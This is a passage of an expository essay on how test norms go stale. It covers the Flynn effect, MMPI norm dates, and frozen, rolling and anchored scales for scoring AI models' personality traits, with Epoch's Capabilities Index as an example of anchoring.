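Old norms distort results most at the extremes. On a scale with a standard deviation of 15, about 2.3% of people fall below a cutoff of 70 for intellectual disability when the test is new. After 18 years, the average person scores 106 on the old norms, so the cutoff is 2.4 standard deviations below average instead of 2, and only 0.8% fall below it. Switching to new norms then nearly triples that share. Science News reports this pattern in American schools, where placements for intellectual disability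 reached their lowest point towards the end of a test's run and rose again when a harder test replaced it.

New norms can change scores even when the test items stay the same. *The woodcock reading mastery test* (2005) compared 899 pupils' scores under the old and updated norms for the same reading test. The updated norms raised their standard scores by 5 to 9 points on average, whereas the Flynn effect would have lowered them.

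Personality tests often go much longer between norm samples. The MMPI-2, the clinical questionnaire that *MindShift* adapted for models, has norms from adults tested in the mid-1980s. The norms for its successor, the MMPI-3, come from adults tested in 2017 and 2018, more than thirty years later. Timmerman and colleagues note that norms count as outdated after 8 years under some test-review systems and after 20 under others. The norms from the 2016 to 2018 volunteers have just reached the 8-year limit.

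The 2014 standards set no such timetable. The passage that Pearson quotes calls for revision when new research, changes in the domain or new conditions of use may make the scores less valid. *Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI)* argues that norms expire because people and their circumstances change, not simply because time passes. It recommends that researchers with no financial stake check the norms, which seems right because publishers profit from new editions.

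Keeping norms current for a pool of models means counting releases instead of years. Contreras tested his pool in March 2026, and by September Anthropic had followed Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

### Unchanged answers, lower score

Replacing the old pool with a new one hides any change that all the models share, because the average z-score in a pool is always zero. If every developer's next model is more agreeable by the same amount, each will get the same z-score as the model it replaced.

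A model that stays the same will seem to move instead. Imagine one that scores 4.20 for agreeableness in 2026 and gives exactly the same answers in 2027:

- **2026 pool** (mean 4.22, standard deviation 0.15): z = −0.13, T = 49, "average"
- **2027 pool** (mean 4.40, standard deviation 0.15): z = −1.33, T = 37, "low"

The other models had become warmer by 1.2 of the old standard deviations, so someone who compared the two T-scores would wrongly conclude that the model had become colder.

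A tester has three ways to deal with this. A frozen pool keeps the 2026 norms, with their date attached, for all later models. A rolling pool drops the oldest models as new ones arrive. An anchored scale assigns permanent scores to a few fixed models and measures all the others relative to them. In the example, let anchor A have a raw score of 4.00 and anchor B one of 4.40, and call these 40 and 60:

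anchored score = 40 + 20 × (raw score − 4.00) / 0.40

| Norms in use in 2027 | The unchanged model | The average new model |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen 2026 pool | T = 49, as before | T = 62 |
| Rolling pool, half old and half new | T = 44, down from 49 | T = 55 |
| Anchored scale | 50, as before | 60, against 51 for the 2026 average |

The rolling pool spreads the problem over more releases without solving it. The model's score of 44 has already fallen below IPIP's "average" band, and the next update will push it lower. This is still the right comparison for a buyer because it shows how the model differs from the models on sale now.

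A frozen pool keeps the shift visible, but its percentiles eventually stop distinguishing new models from one another. After two more shifts of the same size, the typical new model would score 3.6 standard deviations above the 2026 average. It and its competitors would probably outscore every model in the pool, so they would all share the top percentile.

As long as the test doesn't change, a frozen T-score and an anchored score are both the raw score in other units. If the tester replaces some items or rewrites the prompt, the frozen norms no longer apply, because the 2026 norm group never took the new version. The anchor models can take it if they still run.

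Educational testers call this kind of adjustment equating. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) lists several designs for it. In one, two different groups take different forms of a test plus a shared set of items, and their scores on the shared items show how the groups differ. In another, a single group takes both forms. This design is awkward with people, who get tired and remember questions, but a model that starts each conversation afresh does neither. Open-weight anchors can therefore take the old and new forms as often as needed. A dozen anchors from different developers would be safer than two, because other models may respond differently to the new items than those two do.

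### How Epoch fixes its scale

An existing example of anchoring comes from outside personality testing. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, even when the models took different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the underlying equation:

expected performance = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

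Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

The equation doesn't fix the zero point or the unit of C, since adding 10 to every C and every D changes no prediction. Epoch therefore fits the equation on a provisional scale and then stretches and shifts the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150. Because both values are set by definition, they have no margin of error. The table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-5 at 150.00 without an interval, just above Claude Opus 4.5 at 149.93 with an interval from 146.57 to 152.57. The missing interval doesn't mean that Epoch has measured GPT-5 perfectly. The other models' intervals describe their position relative to the two anchors.

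Even this scale isn't entirely fixed. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, Epoch may revisit the anchors, and a model's score can shift slightly when new data on other models are added. An ECI score, like a percentile, should therefore be reported with a date. The anchor's settings matter too. A reply under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* assigns the score of 150 to GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, while the later table assigns it to GPT-5 at high effort.

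A personality scale built this way would need a separate pair of anchor models for each trait, because the two must score far apart on that trait. If their scores differ by only 0.10 points and each has a standard error of 0.03, the size of the scale's unit is uncertain by about 42% (0.03 × √2 / 0.10). With a gap of 0.40 points, this falls to 11%. Both of Epoch's anchors are closed models. A test that is likely to change would do better with open-weight anchors, which can still be run on each new version.

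Moses distinguishes a test's primary scale, which testers use for equating, from auxiliary scales that help readers interpret it. For models, an anchored score would make a good primary scale, and rank in a current pool would make a good auxiliary one. Readers could then see that the model in the example stayed at 50 while the average rose from 51 to 60.

It is sensible for the tester to renew the current pool when the average score of new releases has shifted by half a standard deviation, which is 0.075 points in the example. Nine new models would be enough to detect a shift as large as the 0.18 points above, at about three standard errors, but detecting a shift of only 0.075 points would take many more. When the new norms come out, the tester should score every model on both the old and new norms for one round, so that nobody mistakes the change of norms for a change in a model.
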